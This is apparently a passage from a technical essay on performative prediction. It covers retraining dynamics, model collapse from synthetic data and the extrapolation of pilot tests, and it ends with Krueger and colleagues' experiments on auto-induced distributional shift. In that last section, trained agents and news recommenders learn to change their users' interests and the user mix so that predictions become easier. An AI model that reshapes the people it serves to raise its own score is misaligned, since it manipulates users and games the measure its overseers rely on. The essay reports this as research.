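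Hardt and Mendler-Dünner distinguish learning, or fitting the data as they are, from steering, or moving the data to where prediction is easier. Either can lower performative risk, and a later section covers the incentive to steer. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) points out that stability is much easier to check than optimality. A developer only has to retrain on current data and see whether the model changes. To check optimality, the developer would have to know how every other model would perform on the data that model would have produced.

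### When retraining converges

Suppose a platform predicts how many minutes people will spend on a video. The video's quality earns one minute, and the platform promotes videos with high predictions, which adds $b$ minutes for every minute predicted. If the prediction is $\theta$, mean watch time is $1+b\theta$. Under squared error, the best fit is the mean, so retraining gives

$$\theta_{t+1}=1+b\,\theta_t$$

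With $b=0.5$ and a first prediction of 0, the next predictions are 1, 1.5 and 1.75, and they approach 2, where prediction and watch time agree. With $b=1.2$ they are 1, 2.2 and 3.64, and they pass 186 minutes after 20 rounds. Real viewers run out of time long before that, so the example describes the feedback only until they reach that limit. A negative $b$ describes self-defeating predictions, as when an app calls a road clear and drivers crowd onto it. At $b=-0.5$ the predictions alternate above and below two-thirds as they approach it, and at $b=-1.2$ the swings grow each round.

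In every case, retraining multiplies the distance from the stable point by $b$. Perdomo and colleagues prove a general version of this rule. Let $b$ now be the sensitivity of the data to the model:

$$W_1\big(\mathcal D(\theta),\mathcal D(\theta')\big)\le b\,\lVert\theta-\theta'\rVert$$

The left side is the earth mover's distance, the average distance that probability has to travel to turn one distribution into the other. Let $c$ be the loss's curvature, the least rate at which its slope changes as the parameters change. Let $s$ be its smoothness constant, the greatest rate at which the slope changes as either the parameters or the data change. If $b<c/s$, retraining converges to a single stable model from any start, and

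$$\lVert\theta_t-\theta_{PS}\rVert\le\Big(\frac{bs}{c}\Big)^t\lVert\theta_0-\theta_{PS}\rVert$$

The proof compares two models that are one unit apart. Their data differ by at most $b$, which changes the slope of the loss by at most $bs$. Because the loss has curvature $c$, the best-fitting parameters then differ by at most $bs/c$. If $bs/c$ is below 1, differences between models shrink with every retraining. Squared error has $c=s=2$, so the threshold for $b$ is 1, as in the video example. If each retraining halves the distance between the models, 99% of the initial distance is gone after seven rounds, but if each round removes only 10% of the remaining distance, this takes 44.

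Perdomo and colleagues also show that retraining can fail if any one of the conditions is missing. Suppose $\theta$ lies between $-1$ and $1$, the outcome is $y=b\theta$, and the loss is $y\theta$, which has no curvature. The only stable point is 0, but retraining from any other point jumps between $-1$ and $1$ forever, however small $b$ is. In another example, the outcome is 1 if the prediction is below one half and 0 otherwise, so no prediction is stable.

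Such jumps occur in practice. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, cite Wisconsin public schools, where students' graduation rates jump at the predicted score that decides who gets extra help. They show that a developer can always reach a kind of stability by choosing at random among several models produced by a no-regret method, meaning one whose average loss eventually exceeds that of the best fixed model by at most a negligible amount. In the jumping example, retraining on all the data so far, instead of only the latest round, is such a method, and its predictions approach one half.

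This theorem assumes no limit on how strongly people react or how long they remember earlier models. However, its comparison with the best fixed model uses the data that actually arose, not the data that the fixed model would have produced.

Random choice also avoids a computational obstacle. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) proves that, just past the convergence threshold, finding a single stable model with many parameters is as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in a general game, a problem that probably has no efficient algorithm. This is true even when the loss is quadratic and the population reacts linearly.

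### Populations that remember earlier models

The distribution map assumes that people react to each model as if it were the first. Brown, Hod and Kalemaj (2020), in *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World*, let the reaction depend on the current state of the population as well. If $d_{t-1}$ is the previous distribution of the data and $\theta_t$ is the new model, then

$$d_t=\mathrm{Tr}(d_{t-1};\theta_t)$$

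In this setting, equilibrium requires a pair: a distribution that no longer changes under the model, and a model that fits that distribution best.

Memory can make retraining less stable. In one of their examples, again read as watch time, the mean is 1 plus $b$ times its previous value plus $b$ times the current prediction. Retraining sets the prediction equal to the previous value, so the mean goes from $d$ to $1+2bd$. It converges only if $b$ is below one half. At $b=0.6$, watch time would settle at 2.5 minutes on a platform without memory effects, but here it grows by the same factor of 1.2 as in the earlier runaway case.

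If one model stays in place, watch time builds up over many rounds to $(1+b\theta)/(1-b)$, which for $b=0.6$ is $2.5+1.5\theta$. Raising the prediction by one minute eventually raises watch time by 1.5 minutes, but by only 0.6 minutes in the first round. A developer who measured the effect soon after release would wrongly conclude that retraining was safe.

Memory that only delays the reaction can have the opposite effect. Suppose half of the population responds to each new model and the other half stays the same. The self-defeating feedback of $-1.2$, which caused growing swings, then multiplies the distance from the stable point by only $-0.1$ per round.

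Brown and colleagues also study groups that learn about a new model at different speeds. For example, well-informed loan applicants may adapt to the current rule while others are still responding to an old one. A lender can wait for the slower groups to catch up before it retrains. In their analysis, waiting takes about as long as retraining every round but requires fewer retrainings.

### Several stable points

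If feedback is weak enough for the convergence theorem to apply, there is only one stable model, and retraining leads to it from any starting model. With stronger feedback, there can be several. Suppose a lender charges a high interest rate to a certain type of applicant whenever it predicts that at least 20% of them will default. Of these applicants, 10% default at the normal rate and 25% at the high rate.

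Predictions of 10% and 25% are both stable. A lender whose first model uses data from a good year and predicts 15% will settle on 10%, while one whose first model uses data from a recession and predicts 22% will settle on 25%. Both lenders have the same applicants, and once they settle, each lender's data will keep matching its model. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers for this reason. The feedback must average exactly 1 between two stable predictions, and here a 15-point rise in the prediction raises the default rate by 15 points.

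This process is non-ergodic in the same way as repeatedly tossing a coin drawn once from a bag. The first model plays the role of the draw. If half of all lenders start from each kind of year, the average default rate is 17.5%, but no individual lender has that rate in the long run. Unlike the coin, the first model is chosen by a developer. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (2026) points out that the timing, scale and interface of an early deployment may determine which equilibrium follows, and that developers make these choices when the consequences are hardest to predict.

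Random disturbances may eventually move a population from one equilibrium to another, like the rare swaps of the coin. In some models, though, the expected wait grows exponentially with the population's size.

### A signal the model cannot influence

*Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, July 2026) gives a more hopeful result for strong feedback. Hardt assumes that the model can't influence part of every outcome. For a video, this stable signal might be quality. The mean outcome for item $x$ is $g(x)+b\,f(x)$, where $g(x)$ is the stable signal and $f(x)$ is the deployed prediction.

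The developer retrains with squared error plus a penalty of $k f(x)^2$ on large predictions. Penalties of this kind, known as regularization, normally keep a model from fitting noise in its training data. Here the penalty weakens the feedback:

$$f_{t+1}(x)=\frac{g(x)+b\,f_t(x)}{1+k}$$

If $|b|<1+k$, the predictions converge to $g(x)/(1+k-b)$ from any starting point. When feedback is positive, a large enough penalty therefore always makes the predictions converge, and every final prediction is the same multiple of its signal.

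Suppose quality earns one video 2 minutes and another 1 minute, but the first model predicts 0 and 10. Feedback is 1.2, and the penalty, where there is one, is 0.5.

| Retrainings | Better video, with penalty | Worse video, with penalty | Better video, no penalty | Worse video, no penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 1.33 | 8.67 | 2 | 13 |
| 2 | 2.40 | 7.60 | 4.4 | 16.6 |
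| 7 | 5.27 | 4.73 | 25.8 | 48.7 |

Without the penalty, the worse video stays ahead forever. With it, the better video takes the lead at the seventh retraining, and the predictions approach 6.67 and 3.33, which have the right ratio. The predicted values are still wrong, because people will watch the better video for 10 minutes, not 6.67. Hardt accepts that retraining recovers the ranking of the alternatives but not their absolute values.

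If only the ranking matters, the developer can rescale the predictions to a fixed overall size after each round instead of adding a penalty. The model's direction then converges to the signal's, however strong the positive feedback. If 90% of a click comes from the platform's ranking and 10% from the item's quality, the tangent of half the angle between model and signal shrinks by at least 10% each round.

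### Measuring the feedback

Two retrainings are enough to reveal $b$. The signal is the same in each round, so it cancels out when we subtract one update from the next:

$$b=(1+k)\,\frac{f_{t+2}(x)-f_{t+1}(x)}{f_{t+1}(x)-f_t(x)}$$

The better video's predictions rise by 1.33 and then by 1.07, a ratio of 0.8. Multiplying this ratio by 1.5 gives 1.2. By the update rule, the signal is $1.5\times1.33-1.2\times0=2$.

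Hardt suggests using these numbers to jump directly to the stable point of the unpenalized problem, $g(x)/(1-b)$. This is sensible for $b$ below 1, but for $b=1.2$ it predicts $-10$ minutes for the better video and $-5$ for the worse one. That reverses their order, so a platform should rank by the recovered signal instead. The calculation also assumes exact averages, and with real samples, noise can overwhelm the ratio once successive models are nearly the same.

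A developer can sometimes measure feedback without retraining. Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022), in *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*, first show how much error results from ignoring it. If someone fits a model to data collected under one set of predictions and then deploys another, its squared error rises by $b^2$ times the average squared difference between them. They then ask when a record of past predictions reveals $b$. The record may not be enough if the old model gave everyone with the same features the same score, because the effect of the score is then mixed up with the effect of the features. Some randomness in the scores separates the two effects. Rounding scores to a few levels can also help, because applicants who are almost identical can then receive different scores.

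### Where the stable-signal result fails

Hardt's ranking result assumes that feedback is equally strong for every item. Suppose the feedback from the platform's promotion is 0.2 for the better video and 1.2 for the worse one, perhaps because the worse one has a more tempting thumbnail. With a penalty of 0.5, the predictions converge to $2/1.3=1.54$ for the better video and $1/0.3=3.33$ for the worse one, so the worse video ends up ranked higher whatever the initial predictions. Hardt gives the formula for unequal feedback and notes that the stable point is then no longer a simple rescaling of the signal.

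If the feedback changes over time, two retrainings are no longer enough to identify it. The influence of the first model still fades as long as the feedback stays safely below $1+k$, but the predictions may have no fixed point to approach. Every item must also keep appearing in the data, because a platform that stops showing its lowest-ranked videos will never find out if one of them was good.

The theory covers some nonlinear reactions but not the lender's cutoff, where a penalty can have arbitrary effects. With a penalty of 0.5, a lender in the high-rate equilibrium sees 25% of applicants default, predicts 16.7%, and returns permanently to the normal rate. Now suppose the same lender predicts repayment instead of default and charges the normal rate only if predicted repayment is above 80%. At the normal rate, 90% of applicants repay, but the model predicts 60%, so the lender switches permanently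 to the high rate. The penalty pulls predictions toward zero, so whether it helps applicants depends on which outcome the lender codes as 1. Anagnostides and colleagues warn in general terms that extra regularization can eliminate the meaningful equilibria.

Finally, the proof requires only that the model can't influence the stable signal. The signal doesn't have to be valuable, so a lasting public appetite for outrage would qualify as well as quality does.

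### Language models trained on their own output

People post text written by language models on the web, and developers collect web text to train later models. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) describes an internet increasingly full of synthetic content that nobody can tell apart from human work. Developers also generate training data on purpose, for example to train a small model on the outputs of a large one.

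In 2024 Shumailov and colleagues reported that indiscriminate training on model-generated data caused "irreversible defects" in models. As *Context Collapse* (2026) summarizes their finding, rare events in the original data vanished and the models' behavior narrowed. Researchers now call this model collapse.

The main cause is that each model learns from a finite sample. Suppose a phrase makes up one in 1,000 phrases of human text, and each new model trains on 1,000 phrases from the model before it. The phrase has a 37% chance of being missing from the first sample. A model that only copies frequencies would then never produce it, and neither would any of its successors. Real language models give some probability to almost everything, so they lose phrases more gradually, but the errors still build up. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) proves that for normal distributions, if synthetic data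 fully replace real data in each generation, the expected distance from the original population approaches its maximum.

Hardt's analysis isolates the role of sampling by assuming unlimited data and a perfect fit. A model trained only on its own output then reproduces itself exactly, so nothing collapses, but nothing corrects an existing error either. If a fraction $\lambda$ of each training set comes from the latest model and the rest is real, the model's distribution $P_t$ approaches the real one, $P^*$:

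$$P_t-P^*=\lambda^t\,(P_0-P^*)$$

With 90% synthetic data, 22 rounds remove 90% of the initial error. The real data play the part of the stable signal.

Progress is much slower if the developer keeps all the old synthetic data. If the pool starts with one batch and each round adds another that is 10% real, the error shrinks roughly as $t^{-0.1}$, where $t$ is the number of rounds. After 22 rounds, 76% of the error remains, and removing 90% of it would take about 15 billion rounds. The slowdown matters only if the pool was inaccurate to begin with. If it began as good human data, keeping that data helps protect later models from collapse.

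*Context Collapse* also describes a proof that as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its training set grows. This is compatible with Hardt's result because the proof concerns synthetic data of fixed quality, while the synthetic data in Hardt's loop improve with each model. Both results imply that real data are valuable. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) finds that collapse typically appears within a few generations when fresh real data are too scarce, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes continued use of real human data as the standard remedy.

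### When people's preferences change too

This remedy assumes that human data stay independent of the models. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie et al., 2026) cites evidence that AI assistance changes the tone, vocabulary and meaning of what people write, and that biased writing assistants shift their users' opinions.

In their model, users choose among a generator's outputs, and the next generator trains on the chosen ones, which may be mixed with a fixed set of real reference data. The users' preferences also drift toward the generator's average output. Without reference data, the generator can end up producing only one item, which users prefer to all others. Any item can end up in this position, and one with a large enough initial advantage will. With enough reference data, the system has only one equilibrium and reaches it from any starting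 point.

Wei and colleagues tested this with an image generator and ten classes of pictures. When the simulated users initially preferred airplanes, the share of airplanes rose from about 10% to over 95% in 20 rounds. When they initially preferred cats, cats came to dominate. With 90% reference data, the classes stayed close to equal in both cases.

The experiment is better evidence for lock-in than for changing preferences. A formula, not people, made the choices, and preferences moved only 1% of the way toward the generator's output per round, so most of the effect came from repeated selection. The theorem's bound is also far more conservative than the experimental results. For users with preferences this sharp, it guarantees a single equilibrium only if less than about one part in ten billion of the data is synthetic. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that their constants describe the worst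 case.

The choice of reference data also influences the equilibrium the system reaches. With a reference set containing equal amounts of every class and 50% synthetic data, the shares of frogs, horses, ships and trucks each fell below 8%. A reference set designed to protect these four classes kept each share above 8%, even with 67% synthetic data.

### Accurate predictions of a bad outcome

A stable model is the best fit to the data that results from deploying it, but another model might have lower loss on the data that results from its own deployment. Perdomo and colleagues prove that stable and optimal models are at most $2Lb/c$ apart, where $L$ is the greatest rate at which the loss changes with the data, so the difference is limited when feedback is weak.

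With strong feedback, a stable model can be the worst one available. For the video with a feedback of 1.2, if the platform's predictions can't exceed 10 minutes, retraining pushes the prediction up to 10, which produces a watch time of 13. This prediction is stable because no permitted prediction is closer to 13. Its squared error is 9, and every other permitted prediction would have had a lower error. A prediction of 0, for example, would have led to a watch time of 1 and an error of 1.

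Calibration, meaning that events forecast at 25% happen 25% of the time, doesn't rule this out either. Perdomo's *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows that a predictor can be calibrated on the outcomes it causes and still have the highest possible performative risk. The lender in the high-rate equilibrium is perfectly calibrated but has about twice the squared error of the lender that predicts 10%.

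Even a performatively optimal model only minimizes the loss that its developer chose. Suppose that 60% of a poorer group of applicants default at the normal interest rate and 95% default at a high rate. The lender charges the high rate if it predicts a default risk of 80% or more. Predictions of 60% and 95% are both stable, but the average squared error is 0.24 at 60% and only 0.0475 at 95%, because near-certain outcomes are easier to predict. A developer who considers only accuracy would therefore choose the 95% prediction, even though the high rate it triggers raises defaults from 60% to 95%.

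## Testing on a sample when the whole population will react

Developers often try a new model on a small group of users before they release it to everyone. This pilot lets them see how real people respond to the model, which no test on old data can do. They then have to infer from those responses how the model will perform when the whole population responds.

*Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) examines when this inference is justified. In one example, a navigation company tests a routing model on drivers in San Francisco before releasing it across the Bay Area. In another, job centers in Bavaria use predictions of long-term unemployment to decide who gets job training, and the German employment agency wants to know whether the model will work nationwide.

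### Who reacts to the model

Sometimes only the sample reacts. The company shows its forecasts to the pilot drivers, retrains on their changed behavior, and wants to know how accurate the new model is for drivers who have never seen a forecast and still behave as they did before.

Sometimes only the population reacts, as when a bank trains on old loan records and applicants change their shoes after the launch. In a typical pilot followed by a full release, both the sample and the population react. The pilot drivers change their routes, the company retrains on their data, and the other drivers do the same once they get the app. If the company then keeps retraining on everyone's data, the bound on its total excess error grows by a fixed amount each round.

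### The bound when the sample reacts

The excess risk of a model is its risk minus the lowest risk of any candidate. Suppose the pilot has $n$ people, at most $m$ of them change in any round, and the developer trains the final model after the pilot group has reacted $k$ times. Rodemann and colleagues prove that if only the sample reacts, then with probability at least $1-2\delta$ the excess risk is at most the sum of three terms:

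$$\underbrace{L\left(\frac{\ln(C_a/\delta)}{C_b\,n}\right)^{1/\nu}}_{\text{sampling}}+\underbrace{L\,\frac{s}{c}\,D\,(1+r+\dots+r^{k-1})\left(\frac{m}{n}\right)^{1/p}}_{\text{reaction}}+\underbrace{\frac{2FL}{\sqrt n}\left(12\,\mathfrak C+\sqrt{2\ln(1/\delta)}\right)}_{\text{complexity}}$$

The sampling term bounds how far the pilot group differed from the population before anyone reacted. $L$ is the greatest rate at which the loss changes, $C_a$ and $C_b$ are constants, and $\nu$ is how many numbers describe each person. Halving this term takes $2^\nu$ times as many people, which is 16 times as many if four numbers describe each person and about 270 million times as many if 28 do.

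The complexity term covers the risk of choosing a model that fits the sample by chance. It grows with the variety of candidate models, $\mathfrak C$, and with the largest possible prediction, $F$, and shrinks like Hoeffding's margin as $n$ increases.

The reaction term depends on the share of people whose data changed, $m/n$, and on the greatest possible distance between two people's data, $D$. The exponent $p$ comes from how the theorem measures distance between distributions. With $p=2$, a reaction by 1% of people contributes a factor of 0.1.

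Repeated retraining can amplify this term. As in the results on convergence, the best-fitting model moves by at most $s/c$ when the data move by one unit. The data then respond both to their own earlier change and to the new model, each with sensitivity $b$, so one unit of change can cause up to $r=b(1+s/c)$ units in the next round. If $r$ is 1.2, ten reactions can total about 26 times the first one. If $r$ is 1, they can total ten times the first, and the total can grow linearly with the number of rounds. If $r$ is 0.5, the total never exceeds twice the first, however often the developer retrains.

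For a fixed number of rounds, the sampling and complexity terms vanish as the pilot grows, but the reaction term vanishes only if $m$ grows more slowly than $n$. If 3% of users react, the factor $\sqrt{m/n}$ is 0.17 whether the pilot has 10,000 people or ten million. Rodemann and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between changing the world and learning from it. For example, a job center that helps more of its clients has fewer unchanged records for learning about other people.

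### German job seekers

Rodemann and colleagues illustrated the bounds with administrative records of 60,147 people in Germany who lost their jobs in 2012. Over the next 14 days, at least one recorded attribute changed for 1,816 of them (3%). Under the published bound, with 95% confidence, the loss of a model retrained on the changed records is at most about 0.3 nats higher on the original population than in training. Sampling contributes about 0.01 nats of this and the reaction 0.29.

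A nat is a unit of logarithmic loss. A forecaster who gave probability $q$ to what happened loses $-\ln q$ nats, so a forecast of 50% always loses 0.69. An extra 0.3 nats multiplies the typical probability given to the true outcome by $e^{-0.3}$, or 0.74. If the model typically gave 60% to the true outcome in training, this could fall to 44% for new people under the guarantee, which is worse than always forecasting 50%.

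The figure of 0.3 also appears to be too low. The sampling term in the proof has a fourth root, but the calculation uses a square root. Correcting this raises the term from 0.02 to 0.20. Putting the listed constants into the proof's formula gives a reaction term of at least 0.87. The total is then about 1.07 nats, which is more than the entire loss of someone who always forecasts 50%.

Rodemann and colleagues assume values for other inputs, setting $C_a$ and $C_b$ to 1 and the sensitivity to $m/n$. They present the exercise as an illustration because a real application would need records of past predictions, which agencies seldom have. For the same reason, the 1,816 people include everyone whose records changed, whether or not a prediction contributed to the change. A pilot would need a comparison group to separate the changes due to predictions from the rest.

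In a second exercise, they simulated job training for between 1% and 50% of 41,585 job seekers and assumed that everyone trained found work. As the theory predicts, the bound rises with the share of people trained, which means the guarantee weakens as the reaction grows. But with the constants in the appendix, the reaction term is already 5.6 nats at 1%, and no model they allowed could have a loss above 5.3, so the bound doesn't usefully limit the error.

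### When the pilot group and the population react differently

If both groups react, the bound has to allow for the worst case, in which reactions make the predictions more accurate in the sample and less accurate in the population. Suppose a model is wrong about 20% of people before anyone reacts, and 3% of people in each group react. If everyone who reacts in the pilot turns a wrong prediction into a right one, the error rate there falls to 17%. If everyone who reacts in the population does the reverse, the error rate there rises to 23%. The pilot then understates the population's error rate by six percentage points, twice the share who react, and a larger pilot would not reduce this difference.

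Rodemann and colleagues call the pilot in this case an empirical echo chamber. However, their smoothness condition rules out this case when the pilot is a large random sample. The condition requires that groups with similar data still have similar data after they react to the same model. A large random sample closely resembles the population, so the two must still be similar after they react, and the gap between their losses must shrink as $n$ grows. The worst case therefore requires either an unrepresentative pilot or a reaction that depends on how many people have the model.

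A navigation app's predictions can become wrong when more drivers follow them. Suppose the main road always takes 20 minutes, and a side street takes 10 minutes plus 0.2 minutes for every 1% of drivers who use it. The app predicts that the side street is faster and sends its users there. This is correct in a 1% pilot, where the side street takes 10.2 minutes, but wrong after a release to all drivers, when it takes 30. Choosing the pilot drivers at random would not have prevented the error.

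Economists face the same problem with social programs. *Fixed-Population Causal Inference for Models of Equilibrium* (2025) explains that a policymaker who scales up a pilot has to anticipate both direct effects on participants and indirect effects through the wider market. For example, job training may help a few participants get ahead of other applicants for the same vacancies, but that advantage disappears if everyone is trained. The paper treats a large networked experiment as many overlapping local ones, which can reveal average direct and spillover effects. Predicting the effect of a whole policy may still require further assumptions about how the market works.

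Pilots can also make a new system look worse than it is. *Algorithm Adaptation Bias in Recommendation System Online Experiments* (2025) considers a platform that gives a small share of users a new recommender and compares them with everyone else. Most of the platform's data still come from conditions the old recommender created, so the comparison usually favors the old one. The launch decision depends on how each system performs when everybody uses it, but the experiment never tests the new system at that scale.

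A staged rollout helps because it varies the share of people who have the model. At 1%, 5% and 20% of drivers, the side street takes 10.2, 11 and 14 minutes. These times rise in a straight line with the share of drivers, so a company that plots them can predict 30 minutes at full release. A single 1% pilot would not reveal this trend. The stages must last long enough for people to adapt, though, since a population with memory may show only part of its reaction at first.

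### Which model to release and what to measure

Rodemann and colleagues recommend releasing the initial model, from before anyone in the sample reacted, because its bound on excess risk is the tightest. They also recommend using the later rounds to estimate how many people in the population will react.

The advice about the initial model is about guarantees, so another model may still perform better. In the earlier video example, where the feedback was 0.5, retraining in a pilot with the same feedback would lead to the correct prediction of two minutes, while the initial model would predict only one. The initial model is the cautious choice when the developer doesn't know how the population's reaction compares with the pilot's.

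If 30 people out of 1,000 react in one round, a standard calculation puts the share of the population that would react below about 3.9%, with 95% confidence. If the average stays at 3% over ten rounds, pooling them lowers that limit to about 3.3%. Pooling assumes the rounds are independent, but the same people take part each time, and those who react once may be more likely to react again. If so, ten rounds with one group provide less information than one round with each of ten separate groups.

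Knowing what form the reaction takes is more useful than knowing how many people react. In *PAC Learnability in the Presence of Performativity*, Kirev, Baltadzhiev and Konstantinov (2025) study yes-or-no predictions that change the probability of the outcome by a known linear rule. They show how to use data collected before a model's release to calculate its risk afterward, so any family of models that is learnable in the ordinary sense remains learnable. If the reaction can be arbitrary, learning from the old data alone is impossible.

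Suppose a company forecasts traffic on a road that would otherwise have a 60% chance of a jam. Forecasting a jam lowers that chance to 30%, because drivers avoid the road, while forecasting clear traffic raises it to 64%. On past data, "jam" is the better forecast, with an error rate of 40%. After release, "jam" would be wrong 70% of the time and "clear" 64% of the time. A pilot that measured both reactions would let the company identify "clear" as the more accurate forecast before release. But a jam is more than twice as likely after a "clear" forecast as after a "jam" forecast, so a company that wants less traffic should forecast "jam".

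### Confidence after several rounds

A developer who retrains in stages may also want to know how precisely the data determine the model. Gao, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Inference under Performativity*, construct confidence regions for the model at each round and for the stable model that retraining approaches. The usual method considers only the latest sample. But errors in the previous model affected the data in that sample, so the new model inherits some of its uncertainty. With one parameter, the variance follows

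$$V_{t+1}=g^2V_t+\sigma_t^2$$

where $\sigma_t^2$ is the variance from the current sample and $g$ is how far the next model moves when the current one moves by one unit. If $g=0.57$ and $\sigma_t^2$ stays constant, the intervals eventually need to be about 22% wider than the usual ones.

Gao and colleagues tested this in a simulated loan market with feedback of about that strength. They drew 10,000 new observations per round and repeated the simulation 10,000 times. A standard 95% interval from the first round contained the first model's true parameter 95% of the time, but the stable model's parameter only 4.43% of the time. After 20 rounds, intervals not corrected for inherited error contained their target 88.8% of the time, compared with 94.7% for corrected intervals. With weak feedback, the correction made almost no difference.

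Mahrous and Di Pietro (2026), in *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium*, consider guarantees for individual predictions. Conformal prediction gives a set of possible answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability, such as 90%. To make this guarantee hold for the stable model, they retrain until the model is close to stable, then release it and calibrate the sets on new data. If people's reaction has a sensitivity of $b$, now measured by total variation distance, this takes roughly $1/(1-b)^2$ times as much data as without feedback, which is four times for $b=0.5$ and 100 times for $b=0.9$.

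At $b=1$ or above, no method with a limited sample can guarantee informative sets for every possible reaction. The proof uses two worlds that are almost indistinguishable. In one, the true probability is always slightly above the prediction, say by 0.1 percentage points, and in the other it is slightly below. Retraining moves the prediction toward 99.9% in the first world and 0.1% in the second. At a prediction of 50%, a pilot of 10,000 people estimates the true probability with a standard error of 0.5 points, so it can't reliably show which way retraining will move the prediction.

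### Language models and sudden reactions

Most of these guarantees require a strongly convex loss, one whose curvature never falls below some positive level. Logistic regression with a penalty on large parameters has such a loss, but a large language model doesn't. Swapping two hidden units in a neural network, along with their connections, leaves every output the same, so there is generally no unique best set of parameters. Without strong convexity, the ratio $s/c$ doesn't limit how far retraining can move the model.

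The random mixture of models that Farina and Perdomo propose doesn't require strong convexity. For squared or logarithmic loss, a mixture of $T$ models comes within roughly $1/T$ of stability, but these rates still rely on convexity, which neural networks lack. In *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks*, Mofakhami, Mitliagkas and Gidel (2023) prove that retraining can converge without convexity in the parameters, but they need a different assumption about how the population reacts, stated in terms of the model's predictions.

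In Gao and colleagues' language model experiment, the 1.5-billion-parameter model stays fixed. They train only a small router, which uses five input features to decide whether the model should answer in a fast or a slow mode. The feedback was weak, and the corrected regions performed almost exactly like the uncorrected ones. When the reaction is unknown, their method also requires data from one slightly altered release for each parameter, which is practical for five parameters but not for billions.

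The bounds by Rodemann and colleagues are hard to apply to language models for two further reasons. Text takes far more than 28 numbers to describe, so the sampling term would hardly shrink with any realistic amount of data. Counting $m$ is also hard, because nobody can observe what a chatbot's users would have written without it.

The reaction must also change smoothly with the model, and cutoffs like the one in Wisconsin's schools break this condition. Even when people's preferences have no cutoff, their individual choices can add up to a sudden change. *Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification* (2021) gives an example in which people's scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and raising a score from $x$ to $y$ takes $|x^2-y^2|$ units of effort. If passing is worth 1 unit of effort to them, everyone is willing to reach a cutoff of 1, but the lowest 14% give up when the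 cutoff is 1.01.

Some societies have tipping points, where a small change moves everyone to a different equilibrium. A staged rollout can miss such a point if every stage stays below it. Suppose the side street crosses a bridge that jams completely once 60% of drivers use it. The times at 1%, 5% and 20% would still lie on a straight line, and the company would predict a 30-minute trip for everyone.

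## Models that gain by changing people or their values

In the examples so far, people's reactions were mostly a side effect of deploying a model. Training can also reward a model for causing a reaction. If the reaction is a change in people's opinions or values, the standard they use to judge the model can change along with the data.

### Two ways to raise accuracy

A recommender's accuracy can rise because it predicts its users better or because its users become easier to predict. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) defines "auto-induced distributional shift" as any change in the distribution of an algorithm's inputs that the algorithm itself causes. A news site can change who reads it, for example by promoting inflammatory articles that drive moderate readers away. It can also change what each reader wants, since seeing a false story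 even once makes people more likely to believe it.

Such shifts can be beneficial. When a collision warning makes a driver brake in time, the predicted collision doesn't happen. Fybish and Susnjak (2025), in *When Predictions Shape Reality*, compare two medical cases. In one, a model predicts that a patient will soon be readmitted, so hospital staff arrange follow-up care and the patient stays well. In the other, a model predicts that a patient will die, so doctors withdraw life-saving treatment and the patient dies. Scoring the models only on accuracy penalizes the first for helping to prevent a readmission and rewards the second for helping to cause a death.

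### How a change in training can activate an incentive

An incentive can exist without affecting what a model learns. Making users more predictable might raise a recommender's future accuracy, but a training algorithm that only compares immediate results cannot reinforce that behavior. Krueger and colleagues tested whether a routine change in the training procedure could lead a model to act on such an incentive while the reward stayed the same.

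One of their tests is a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which an agent plays against its own previous move. It earns the following rewards:

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last time | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated last time | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always earns half a point more now but reduces the reward on the next move by a full point. An agent that always defects averages −0.5, while one that always cooperates averages 0. Cooperation here stands for giving up immediate reward to make the environment more favorable later, such as by making users more predictable. The researchers trained the agents on immediate reward alone, so they intended the agents to defect.

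With ordinary training, the agents almost always defected. The researchers then added population-based training, which tunes the learning process by training many agents in parallel and regularly replacing the lowest-scoring fifth with copies of the highest-scoring fifth. Each agent still learned only from immediate rewards, but in large populations with frequent replacement, the agents often ended up cooperating. One reason is that selection after several moves favors agents whose earlier moves improved their own situation.

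The same thing happened in a task where the model had to predict two random numbers. Both averaged zero, so zero was the best prediction for each. But a prediction above 0.5 for one number removed all the randomness from the other in the next round. Such a prediction added at least 0.25 to the squared error in the current round and made the next round easier. Population-based training often produced models that made these predictions.

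Training on immediate rewards doesn't guarantee short-sighted behavior, even without selection over several steps. The researchers also tested Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action, and gave future rewards no weight. From starting conditions chosen to make cooperation possible, 10 of 30 runs settled into mostly cooperating. An agent that cooperates on one move has usually cooperated on the move before, so Q-learning credited the current cooperation with rewards that the previous move had earned.

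Krueger and colleagues proposed a remedy called context swapping, which rotates the learners through separate copies of the environment. If one learner invests in a copy, the next learner to arrive gets the benefit, so selection no longer favors the investor. In the simple tests, this reduced cooperation to nearly the level of ordinary training. Cooperation still occurred up to 20% of the time with ten agents and replacement after every move.

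Context swapping failed in a more realistic simulation of a news recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article. Showing users an article increased their interest in its topic, and users who liked what they saw came back more often. The researchers ran 20 trials, each with 20 recommenders, with and without population-based training. Population-based training raised accuracy sooner, but it also changed users' interests and the mix of users faster. After a few hundred steps, usually only one type of user was left. Context swapping probably failed because the user populations became different from one another, so a good recommendation for one could be a bad one for another.

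In comparisons of recommenders with equal accuracy, population-based training caused more shift than ordinary training only above 60% accuracy. Below that it caused less, so a test on weak recommenders would have missed the problem.

Krueger and colleagues built the feedback into their simulation, so their results aren't evidence of how strongly real readers react. The results do show that the reward alone doesn't determine which incentives a system acts on. By the same logic, a platform that tests several versions for months and keeps the one with the most loyal users could favor versions that change people, even if each version only predicts the next click.

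### Performative power

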